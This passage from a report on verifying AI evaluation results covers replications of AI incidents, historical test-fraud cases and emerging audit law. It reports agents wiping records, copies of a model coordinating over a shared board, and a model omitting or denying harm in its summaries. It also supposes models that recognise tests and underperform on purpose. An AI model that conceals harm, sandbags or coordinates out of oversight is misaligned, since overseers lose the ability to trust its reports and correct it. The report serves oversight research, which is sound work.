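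effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs, which is good evidence for the reported cause.

The comparison is sound only if the replication meets five conditions:

1. A reckless agent can cause the harm when the hazard is present.
2. Not even a reckless agent can cause it when the hazard is absent.
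3. The two copies differ only in the hazard.
4. An agent that does the task in an ordinary way will come across the hazard, without more pressure than the report describes.
5. Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill any gaps.

The first three make the difference in harm rates a fair estimate of the hazard's effect. The last two determine whether the experiment is about the reported incident or a different one. At the end of each run, code rather than a model inspects the files, accounts and messages to determine whether harm occurred.

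Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports and built 108 replications of 96 incidents, at an average cost of $3.28 each. Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek ran three times in each replication. Depending on the model, they caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% of control runs.

| Result for the five models together | Replications |
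|---|---|
| Supported: harm significantly more common with the hazard | 32 |
| Suggestive: some harm, but too little to be significant | 23 |
| Harm, but no control to compare it with | 2 |
| Not reproduced: no harm in any run with the hazard | 51 |

Wang and colleagues' headline figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications. In the main runs, which used current models, it did so in 57 of 108, or 53%. The 89% also counts later attempts at the 51 failures. Of these, 23 worked unchanged with older or weaker models, and another 16 worked after the team allowed more turns, added missing product details or removed elements that the reports lacked. A regulator who wants to know whether a cause still matters should look at the 32 supported cases, though five of those had controls that differed from the first copy in more than the hazard.

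A replication that finds no harm is weak evidence against a report, because even after 15 runs without harm, the true rate could be as high as 20%. The reports also tend to leave out the conversation that led up to the harmful step, so the replication's builders have to guess it, and the result depends heavily on their guess. When a different AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, only 6 of the 11 pairs agreed on whether the incident recurred.

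ROGUE-AI also tested one part of the Hugging Face incident, the agents' first decision to coordinate. It put 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers and gave half of them a task that they could not finish without another agent's key. When a line in the configuration listed a shared message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for their key. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 posted. Wang and colleagues calculate that chance would produce such a difference about three times in ten thousand. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the calculation treats the agents as independent although they were reading one another's posts. The experiment also used a different company's model and left out the attack. It supports the idea that a shared channel is enough to start coordination, but only METR's reading of the original messages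 could show what OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve.

The replications also show that an agent's own words reveal little about the harm it does. In 164 harmful runs by two of the models, the agent never named the hazard before it acted, although in 64 of them it had already read tool output that showed the hazard. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs. A verifier who read only the agent's reasoning and closing summary would have missed most of the harm. The run record of an evaluation should therefore include the final state of everything the model could change, captured by a program that the model cannot reach.

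## Case reports: falsified and selected test results in regulated industries and AI

Outsiders have been reading AI run records for only a few years. Regulators of medicines, nuclear fuel, building materials and cars have dealt with false test results for much longer, and inspectors, courts and public inquiries have reconstructed several cases in detail. The questions for each case are what was wrong with the result, how somebody found out, and whether a tamper-evident log, a second run or a changed test would have caught it sooner.

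### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. Chemical and drug companies paid it to test their products on animals and report any harm. Rosner and Markowitz report in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* that IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, or between 35% and 40% of all tests in the country's private laboratories.

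Much of this work was unreliable, and IBT had invented some of it. According to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a short history by an association of research quality professionals, an expert from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited the laboratory because of mistakes and inconsistencies in the safety data. The expert found animals in unhealthy conditions, incomplete data and wholly fabricated records. Regulators later audited several hundred IBT studies and rejected more than two-thirds of them. Courts eventually convicted employees of IBT and of Monsanto, an IBT customer.

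A tamper-evident log would have helped by preserving contradictory entries. If a technician recorded a rat's death in March and somebody later invented its weight for June, IBT could not have removed the March entry undetected. But the log would not have stopped anyone from entering a plausible weight for a rat that nobody had weighed.

Repeating the studies would have exposed far more, but a long-term toxicity study in rats takes about two years, so no regulator could repeat thousands of them as a routine check. Re-running an AI evaluation may take only hours, which makes it a much more realistic safeguard than repeating toxicity studies was.

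### Good Laboratory Practice

A wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories, and the FDA responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which RQA dates to June 1979. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data, adopted matching standards for pesticides and toxic chemicals.

The rules mostly concern records. Before a study starts, the laboratory must approve a written protocol, and any later change needs a signed reason. The laboratory must keep the raw data, meaning the original worksheets, notes and printouts needed to reconstruct the final report. Technicians make paper entries in ink, and sign and date each one. If they correct an entry, they must leave the old value legible and explain the change. The raw data go into an archive for a set number of years.

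Each laboratory also needs a quality-assurance unit, whose members take no part in the studies they check. They inspect the work in progress, compare the final report with the raw data, and sign a statement listing the dates of their inspections. The unit also keeps a master schedule of all studies, with each study's sponsor, start date and current status. Studies abandoned after bad results should still appear on the schedule, so it works like the register of runs that a verifier would want from an AI developer.

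The unit is not fully independent, because the laboratory's own management employs it. FDA inspectors also don't normally read its findings, on the theory that auditors will write more frankly if the government won't read what they write. Instead, inspectors visit the laboratory, pick finished studies and trace figures in the reports back to the raw data. If a laboratory refuses entry, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application. The burden of proof is therefore on the laboratory, as it is on the developer in a safety case.

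Good Laboratory Practice rules did not end fraud. In 1991 federal investigators examined allegations that Craven Laboratories in Texas had falsified measurements of pesticide residues. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probes Claim That Lab Falsified Data on Pesticides* reported that the EPA had identified more than a hundred Craven studies submitted since 1975. A court later sent the laboratory's owner to prison. The rules make fabrication more laborious and give inspectors records to compare, but staff who collude can still produce a complete and orderly set of false records.

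### How drug regulators check data today

Laboratories now keep most raw data on computers, where corrections don't leave crossed-out entries as they do on paper. Since 1997, FDA rules on electronic records have required an audit trail, a computer-generated list of who created, changed or deleted each record and when. The old value must stay readable after a change, and the company must keep the trail for as long as it keeps the record.

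These rules do not require the hashes or outside witnesses of a tamper-evident log, so the reliability of the audit trail depends heavily on who administers the computer. An administrator may be able to switch the trail off or set the clock back. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity therefore recommends that administrators not be responsible for the records' content. It also recommends that whoever reviews the data review the audit trail.

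The same guidance prohibits "testing into compliance", which means testing sample after sample until one passes. Some laboratories had disguised this by labelling tests of real samples as equipment checks and starting the official test only after seeing the results. An inspector can find such runs by searching the instrument's files for tests missing from the official record. An AI developer who privately tries several harnesses before registering an evaluation is doing much the same thing as these laboratories.

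For a new medicine, the FDA also receives data on individual patients, and its statisticians re-run the company's analysis. This can expose an arithmetic error or a choice of statistical method that favors the medicine, but if the patients were invented, re-running the analysis would reproduce the company's result. Inspectors therefore visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial and compare the submitted figures with patients' charts and laboratory printouts.

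In 2014 French inspectors visiting the Indian research company GVK Biosciences found that staff had manipulated volunteers' heart traces in trials of generic medicines over at least five years. The European Medicines Agency then recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines that relied on the company's trials, because the companies selling them could not show that the trials were sound. The agency had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective.

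### Copied measurements at British Nuclear Fuels

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made fuel pellets from uranium and plutonium oxides at Sellafield in north-west England. POST's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a parliamentary briefing from April 2000, describes how the company checked the pellets' size. A laser gauge measured the diameter of every pellet at three points and rejected any that were too large or too small. After a visual inspection, workers measured about 5% of the remaining pellets by hand and typed the results into a spreadsheet. Workers falsified this last check, which the customer had requested. *The Misuse of Spreadsheets in the Nuclear Fuel Industry* reports that they copied measurements from the spreadsheets of earlier lots and changed the lot and batch numbers so that each copy looked genuine.

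On 20 August 1999 a member of the plant's quality-control team noticed that successive lots had similar data. Two weeks later a worker admitted the falsification. BNFL informed the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the safety regulator, on 10 September, the same day the *Independent* newspaper told the company it planned to publish the story. The inspectors concluded that four of the plant's five shifts had taken part in the falsification to varying extents.

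BNFL first assured its Japanese customer, Kansai Electric, that the checks on fuel already delivered were genuine. But BNFL's own investigation then found irregularities in another lot, and Kansai withdrew its application to use the fuel, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Kansai cancels MOX burning* reports. By mid-December the inspectors had told the Japanese government that four of the eight fuel assemblies in Japan were under suspicion.

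The inspectors had also checked statistically for copying, but missed a case. Green Action's *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) quotes their explanation that somebody had copied a large section of one spreadsheet to a different position in another. Green Action campaigned against the fuel, and its harsher accusations need caution, but the quoted admission shows how such a check can fail. A program that compares each row only with the same-numbered row in another spreadsheet would miss a block pasted fifty rows lower.

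A better method is to search for the same run of readings at any position. Suppose each lot has 200 hand measurements and each measurement can take ten equally likely values. The chance that 15 consecutive readings from a given position in one lot match 15 from a given position in another is 10^-15. Each pair of lots has about 35,000 pairs of positions, and the 392 lots that the inspectors analysed make about 77,000 pairs, so the expected number of accidental matches across all pairs is about 0.000003. Real diameters cluster around the target size, so a real search would need longer runs. The same principle works for AI transcripts copied from an earlier evaluation.

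Kansai also compared the hand measurements with the laser measurements for the same lots, and examined 16 lots in which the two distributions differed especially widely. In some, the hand measurements had peaks that did not appear in the full set of pellets. The inspectors answered that the two checks could differ for legitimate reasons, so a mismatch is a reason to look closer but does not prove copying.

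A tamper-evident log would not have prevented this if workers still typed in the numbers, because it would have stored the copied ones too. A log that took each reading directly from the gauge, with its time, would have left workers little to type, and a block of pasted numbers would have stood out because its entries would all have arrived at once. Re-measuring a few pellets would also have worked, but only before BNFL sealed them in metal tubes and shipped them to Japan.

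The inspectors judged the fuel safe because the laser had checked every pellet. Green Action replied that the laser took all three readings close to the middle of the pellet. It said that BNFL had agreed this arrangement with its customers in 1995 and that the inspectors had not known about it. If that account is right, the inspectors excused a false check by relying on another that they had not fully examined.

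Nobody established why the workers did it. The inspectors, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, blamed a "systematic management failure" and mentioned the tedium of the job, the poor design of the plant and the ease of manipulating the computer system. The government told Parliament that in one case in 1996, someone accidentally deleted a German customer's measurements, which had already passed, and staff filled the gap with data from an earlier lot (Hansard, 2000). When this came out, the operator of the German reactor shut it down to replace the fuel. A second copy of the log would have removed the temptation, as would a rule that lets staff report lost data without penalty.

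### The fire tests behind Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) examines how manufacturers tested the products used in the tower's new outer walls. Two of its findings concern test results that were genuine but incomplete.

To sell its insulation for buildings taller than 18 metres, Celotex needed a complete wall to pass a large fire test, and it hired the testing company BRE to run it. In February 2014 flames rose over the top of the test wall, and BRE stopped the test after 26 minutes. The wall passed a second test in May, after Celotex used thicker outer panels and added thin boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the top of the wall and at the level where sensors measured the temperature. Celotex covered these boards with thinner panels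 so that the surface looked almost continuous.

Neither BRE's description of the wall nor Celotex's marketing mentioned the extra boards. The Inquiry concluded that BRE's test officer knew about the boards and deliberately omitted them, which he denied. Celotex also did not disclose the failed first test.

BRE's report still contained a photograph of workers dismantling the wall that clearly showed the white boards. Celotex asked BRE to remove it and BRE kept it, but two BRE reviewers approved the report without asking what the white layer was. In October 2014 a new product manager at Celotex learned about the boards, wrote "WTF?" on her copy of the report and told nobody. A tamper-evident log would have protected the photograph, but the photograph survived without one. The report needed a reader who compared the pictures with the list of materials.

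A log of deliveries might have been more useful. BRE could not produce a complete file for the first test or a delivery note for the boards in the second. The Inquiry heard no credible explanation for the missing note. It also learned that the test officer had spent several days at BRE's offices with unsupervised access to the files while preparing his witness statement. If BRE had sent the hash of each delivery note to an outsider in 2014, the Inquiry could at least have established whether the note had existed.

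A second laboratory that followed BRE's description would have built the wall without the boards. If that wall had failed, the failure would have cast doubt on the description. But the thicker panels might have been enough for it to pass, and a Celotex witness recalled BRE's officer expressing that opinion. A successful retest would then have seemed to confirm an inaccurate report. The same could happen in an AI evaluation if the developer omits a component of the harness from its description and the verifier gets a similar score without it.

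NHBC, an outside body that approves and insures new homes, rightly refused to accept Celotex's test data, although it had not discovered the deception. It refused because the test did not represent all the ways builders would use the insulation, so the result did not support the claim.

Arconic, which made the tower's aluminium and plastic cladding panels, withheld a test result. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a frame or have them folded into shapes called cassettes and hung on rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both versions. The riveted version received a European "B" rating, though an Arconic manager later wrote of "arranging" the system to pass. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off too much heat.

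Arconic's staff called the cassette result a rogue and did not repeat the test, though the European procedure gave them a fair way to check it. The procedure requires at least three specimens. If their average fails, the laboratory may test two more, after which it drops the highest and lowest results and averages the rest. Arconic tested one cassette specimen and kept telling customers that the product was rated B in either form. Its later tests confirmed the bad result.

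In 2007 Arconic applied for a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, which assesses building products. The application form asked for all relevant data from the previous three years, and the contract required full details of any tests. Arconic sent the test result for riveted panels and left out the one for cassette panels, the type later used on Grenfell Tower. The Board shares some of the blame, because it issued a certificate covering both types even though the rating in the French report explicitly applied only to riveted panels.

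Repeating the riveted test in the same arrangement would probably have produced another pass. A cassette test or a complete list of the French laboratory's tests would have exposed the danger at once. The Board could easily have asked for the list, because it and the laboratory belonged to an association whose members accepted one another's data.

The Inquiry had much more trouble getting the evidence afterwards. Arconic argued that a French law barred it from giving documents to a foreign investigation. British police eventually obtained many of them through two European Investigation Orders, but three company witnesses in continental Europe refused to testify. A verifier who may need records from another country should arrange access to them before anything goes wrong.

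### Volkswagen's emissions software

To certify a new car in the United States, a laboratory runs it on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds and analyses the exhaust. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test, and the instruments measured their exhaust accurately. But the engine software used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect when a test was under way, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the notice of violation the EPA issued in September 2015.

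A tamper-evident log of the official emissions test would have been accurate, and repeating the test would have produced a pass every time. The first solid evidence came from road tests in 2013, when researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made instrument error an unlikely explanation.

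Volkswagen told regulators that the cause was technical and recalled the cars for a software update. California's air regulator then tested updated cars on the road and in the laboratory. In the laboratory, it repeated one part of the official test sequence instead of running the whole sequence, and emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen admitted the truth only after the regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

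The California test shows that a changed test can be simple. It has to differ from the official one in whatever feature the product uses to recognise it. The tester doesn't know which feature that is, so it makes sense to vary several. An AI model that recognises an evaluation and deliberately does badly raises the same problem, because repeating the evaluation in the developer's harness will keep producing the low score.

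### Private entries on an AI leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI involves no false data and comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the organisers let a few large companies enter unreleased models privately, see the scores and publish only those they liked. Meta had 27 private variants on the leaderboard in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models.

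Choosing the best of many scores inflates the published one, even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by running simulations and entering private variants of their own. They also found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. The version of Llama 4 that ranked second in April 2025 was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the version released to the public ranked far lower when the organisers added it.

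Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also makes language models, and they are open about their stake in the matter. They had noticed that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than the big companies' models did, and they learned about the private testing when they asked the organisers about this in November 2024. The organisers have disputed several of the study's claims. The count of 27 may not be exact, because only the organisers have the full list and the researchers had to infer who owned the anonymous models, partly from the models' own answers about their identity.

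Singh and colleagues recommend that the organisers permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. A tamper-evident log of entries would enforce the first rule and reveal models removed without notice. The organisers had officially listed 47 models as retired, but the study found that they had effectively removed 205. New votes on a published model might show that its first score was lucky, but they could not show how many other variants the company had tested.

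Private entries also gave companies more of the users' questions, which are useful for training. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Repeating the evaluation on the same leaderboard would reproduce this gain every time, so only questions from a different source would show whether the model had improved in general.

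Meta and the other companies wanted high scores, but a developer that needs a low score could use the same freedom to publish only the lowest of 27 scores.

### The frauds that nobody found

These cases came to light mostly by luck, through inconsistent data, an alert colleague, a fatal fire, a research project on road emissions and a competitor's complaint. An Arconic executive accepted at the Inquiry that, without the fire, the cassette results would probably have stayed secret. The known cases are a biased sample because they exclude frauds that were never discovered.

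Case reports cover only the frauds that were discovered, which makes falsifiers look clumsier than they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of 100 frauds use copied data and half use carefully invented data, and that investigators discover 60% of the copying and 5% of the invention. They will know of about 32 cases, more than 90% of which will involve copied data. A regulator who designed checks from these reports would concentrate on duplicates and miss the invented data, which accounts for half the frauds. Case reports also leave out frauds that people considered but abandoned because an inspector might come, so they can't show how well the existing rules deter fraud.

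The table is therefore a guide to how each check works and no basis for estimating how often it would succeed.

| Case | Tamper-evident log | Second run of the same test | Changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBT's animal studies | Partly: it preserves contradictions but accepts invented observations | Yes, but each long-term study takes about two years | Unnecessary |
| BNFL's copied measurements | Yes, if readings come straight from the gauge | Yes, before the pellets are inside sealed tubes | Unnecessary |
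| Celotex's hidden boards | Only if someone independent records the materials | Uncertain: a wall without the boards might also pass | Yes, with walls like those on real buildings |
| Arconic's withheld result | Yes, if the laboratory registers every test | No, the riveted panels would probably pass again | Yes, with cassette panels |
| Volkswagen's software | No, the record was accurate | No, it confirms the false impression | Yes, on the road or with an altered laboratory sequence |
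| Private leaderboard entries | Yes, if the organisers log and publish every entry | Partly: it may lower a lucky score but cannot reveal the other entries | Partly: it exposes tuning to the leaderboard but not the number of entries |

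## What regulators and treaty verifiers could require

Governments may one day agree to ban development of the most capable AI models without an approved safety case. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They note that it is difficult to make sure developers correctly ran the experiments their safety cases cite, and suggest re-running the experiments or keeping an experiment log that is secure against tampering.

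The suggestion takes up only one sentence of an appendix, so it is a starting point for research. A treaty is also the hardest setting for it, because the inspected party may be a government.

### Experiments under a treaty

In Scher and Thiergart's outline, a developer submits its safety case to an international body, which approves or rejects it. The case sets out the model's design, the training data, the evaluations, the filters on the model's outputs and the permitted uses. Verifiers then check that the developer keeps to it. They re-run parts of the training, repeat evaluations or run them in secure enclaves, and confirm that the filters are working. The developer keeps the weights in a few secure data centres so that checking the filters is manageable.

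A developer might depart from its case because the experiments and monitoring are expensive, or because the case limits what it can sell. If the body approved a model only for AI research, the developer could not use it to run a drug company, however profitable that might be.

Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater is a state with a large budget and expert hackers. To re-run experiments, both sides would need a data centre they trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Enclaves might remove that need, but today's chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. If governments wanted verification soon, inspectors would need more access to make up for the immature technology, for example by reading the developer's code.

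Two governments could send each other the latest roots of their evaluation logs every hour without needing a shared data centre or stronger chips. The roots would reveal almost nothing about the logs' contents. At first they would be weak evidence, since a state could log invented transcripts. They would become more useful if the governments later built a data centre they both trusted and re-ran old evaluations there. Without the roots, a state could spend the intervening years preparing a consistent false record.

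### A national approval agency

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes an easier setting, in which one government regulates the companies on its own territory. It proposes a US agency that would approve AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft:

1. Before training, the agency checks the developer's safety and security measures and authorises the training.
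2. During training, the agency lists the requirements that the model must meet before release, and the developer plans experiments to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and argues from the results that the model meets the requirements.
4. The agency checks the results and the arguments, and decides whether the developer may release the model.

A developer in a hurry might report fraudulent experiments, so the agency would decide in advance which experiments its staff would observe, and would replicate a representative sample of them. The FAA also samples, because replicating every experiment would often be infeasible. Deception may be harder to detect in AI than in aviation, so *Certified Safe* suggests that the agency keep its choice of experiments secret from the developer. Over time, the agency could also build up its own private experiments.

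A representative sample can easily miss the one result on which the safety case depends. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, outside assessors who replicate tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. An agency could also concentrate on those results and use representative sampling only for the rest.

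Observers can also hash the weights as the harness loads them and compare the hash with that of the model the developer wants to release. A later repeat cannot show which weights the official run used. But observers see only the official run, and the developer may have rehearsed it many times.

The agency's main advantage over a treaty verifier is that it can refuse approval. A company that won't hand over its records can't sell its model. If a government withholds records, a treaty body may be able to do little more than report the refusal to the other members.

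### Four levels of assurance

The less a verifier trusts the developer, the more checking it needs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that significant investment begins soon.

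| Level and duration | How auditors check test results | What can still escape them | Ready | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weeks to a few months | They run their own private tests through the API | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: months | They reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations and read samples of its logs | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
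| 3: several years | They monitor continuously, using logs and computing records with cryptographic provenance | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring, collusion, compromised chips | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: continuous | They use tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Completely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

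At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, they rely mainly on direct evidence, and reproducing evaluations should expose carelessness and some selective reporting. Level 3 introduces cryptographic provenance, meaning hashes and signatures that tie a record to the computation that produced it. Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party still would not rely on a level 3 audit when the stakes were very high. Level 4 is for such a party, which might be a rival state. Several independent teams inspect the company, some of them destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and employees can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing or theft.

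Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They reserve tamper-evident logging for level 4 because they mean a log of everything the company's computers do. A log of one evaluation is far simpler, and software for it already exists. In a level 1 audit, a regulator could require such a log, which would at least stop the company from editing its results before the auditors arrived.

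The dates for the upper levels look optimistic. Level 3 includes proof of training as an example of provenance, and researchers have broken a leading method for producing such proofs. Level 4 is supposed to detect even fairly small hidden training runs, which nobody can yet do reliably.

By January 2026, auditors had run early pilots at level 1. The double-blind pilot in August tested a secure way to give auditors access, but they saw only the model's answers, so it too was close to level 1. METR's investigation at OpenAI went deeper into the company's internal records, but it lasted six days and covered one incident. A level 2 audit would take months and cover the company's wider practices.

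### The law in October 2026

The EU has the most detailed rules on outside testing. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them and document their adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a summary for laboratory staff, explains that developers can comply by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

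The code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each new model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The evaluators should get enough computing power, staff and documentation, and the code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Where security allows, access may include the model's internal values and a version with minimal safeguards. Signatories must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing these standards in August 2026.

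These outside evaluations are closer to replication than to re-execution, so they test the safety claim more than the accuracy of the developer's own score.

California's SB 53 covers developers that have used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, called large developers, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Kodama and Chen cite false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk as an example of a violation. A fabricated result in a published risk assessment could therefore be illegal, but someone would have to discover it first. The law protects employees who report violations, and a colleague who saw bad runs being removed may be the state's best source. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at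 most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

California's governor signed a second law, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. An August amendment, which the software trade association BSA welcomed, made clear that developers do not have to hire one. CIO Dive reports that a companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

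New York came close to requiring records that would let outsiders repeat a developer's tests. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to record and keep information on specific tests and their results, according to JD Supra. The bill called for enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure.

That duty may no longer exist. In March 2026 the governor signed an amended version, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, however, says the core transparency requirements remain largely intact. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the third-party audits that appeared in earlier drafts. The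 law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first US state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, auditors also get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

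| Law | Status in October 2026 | Test records | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforcement due from August 2026 | Developers document adversarial tests and keep incident records for at least five years | Independent evaluation of each new model, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | Large developers send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No compulsory audit |
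| California SB 813 | Signed, with agency duties due by January 2028 | No new duty for developers | Voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended, in force from January 2027 | Original duty to retain test details may be gone | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from January 2028 | Developers keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years | Annual independent audit |

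The Illinois audit covers only compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, according to the text quoted by DLA Piper (2026). An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran every test it committed to in its framework without checking that any of the scores were right. The unredacted documents that the developer keeps also contain much less than a full set of run records.

But the same rule gives developers and regulators a simple way to strengthen the evidence. If a developer promises in its framework to register every evaluation run with an outside witness before the run starts, California makes that promise binding, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor can ask for the register. A state could also require every developer's framework to include such a register.

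### Cost and independence

The Frontier Model Forum objects that comprehensive replication takes substantial time and computing resources. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models to have an AI model read the records, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That sum did not cover re-running the evaluation in which the attack began.

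These sums are large for a non-profit but small for the companies being audited. For a company that only just counts as large under SB 53, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of annual revenue, and a $5 million audit about 1%. Cost is therefore a good reason to limit re-runs to the results that matter, but not to skip them entirely.

If the developer pays, investigators can end up relying on the developer's own models. OpenAI gave the investigators free credits, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. Greenblatt, who helped lead the investigation, called it a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so heavily on AI. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them, but they could have reduced this risk by having another company's model read a sample of the same transcripts.

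Auditors may be lenient with the companies that pay them. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that in Illinois, the fee must be the auditor's only financial interest in the developer and must not depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues consider such a rule necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring the next contract. Celotex paid the fire-testing company BRE, whose report left out the boards that had helped Celotex's wall pass.

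Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that a supervisory body check the auditors' work. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. A regulator could arrange this by charging all developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. Few people have the expertise, though, and many of them own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let these experts work on narrow technical questions if they disclosed their holdings.

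The EU can also call on a scientific panel of 60 public experts, which began work in June 2026 and has no more than three members from any one country. The Next Web reports that the panel can issue an alert about a dangerous model, which lets the Commission use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand a developer's documents. These powers do not settle who would pay for the computing if the panel wanted to re-run a test.

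### Confidentiality and access

Developers' other main objection is that outsiders could leak their secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) take this objection seriously in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each token can work out parts of its design. A malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Even an honest evaluator who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another.

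Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage such risks. Evaluators can work through an interface that never exposes the weights, with temporary accounts and a record of everything they open. They can read the most sensitive documents in a guarded room at the company's offices. Brundage and colleagues add that companies preparing for a merger let a separate "clean team" read confidential files and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Developers also worry about the staff time evaluators take up, which Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing with standard contracts and a single point of contact.

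These replies are persuasive for most tests, but less so for the most hazardous ones. A full record of an evaluation about biological weapons might contain the instructions the test is supposed to keep from attackers. A regulator could have the developer keep the record in a secure archive, with a hash stored elsewhere, and let a few experts with security clearance re-run the test at the archive.

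Developers could also use security rules to slow an awkward inquiry. Illinois lets them impose their own security and confidentiality protocols on auditors, according to Wilson Sonsini. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an independent mediator settle such disputes quickly. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

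How much a verifier can check depends on the kind of access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Black-box access** lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning. This is enough to repeat a test.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as token probabilities.
- **White-box access** lets evaluators examine all the model's internal workings and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities.

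Re-running an experiment exactly requires the model's weights or an enclave that holds them, but evaluators often get only black-box access and very little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the EU's code.

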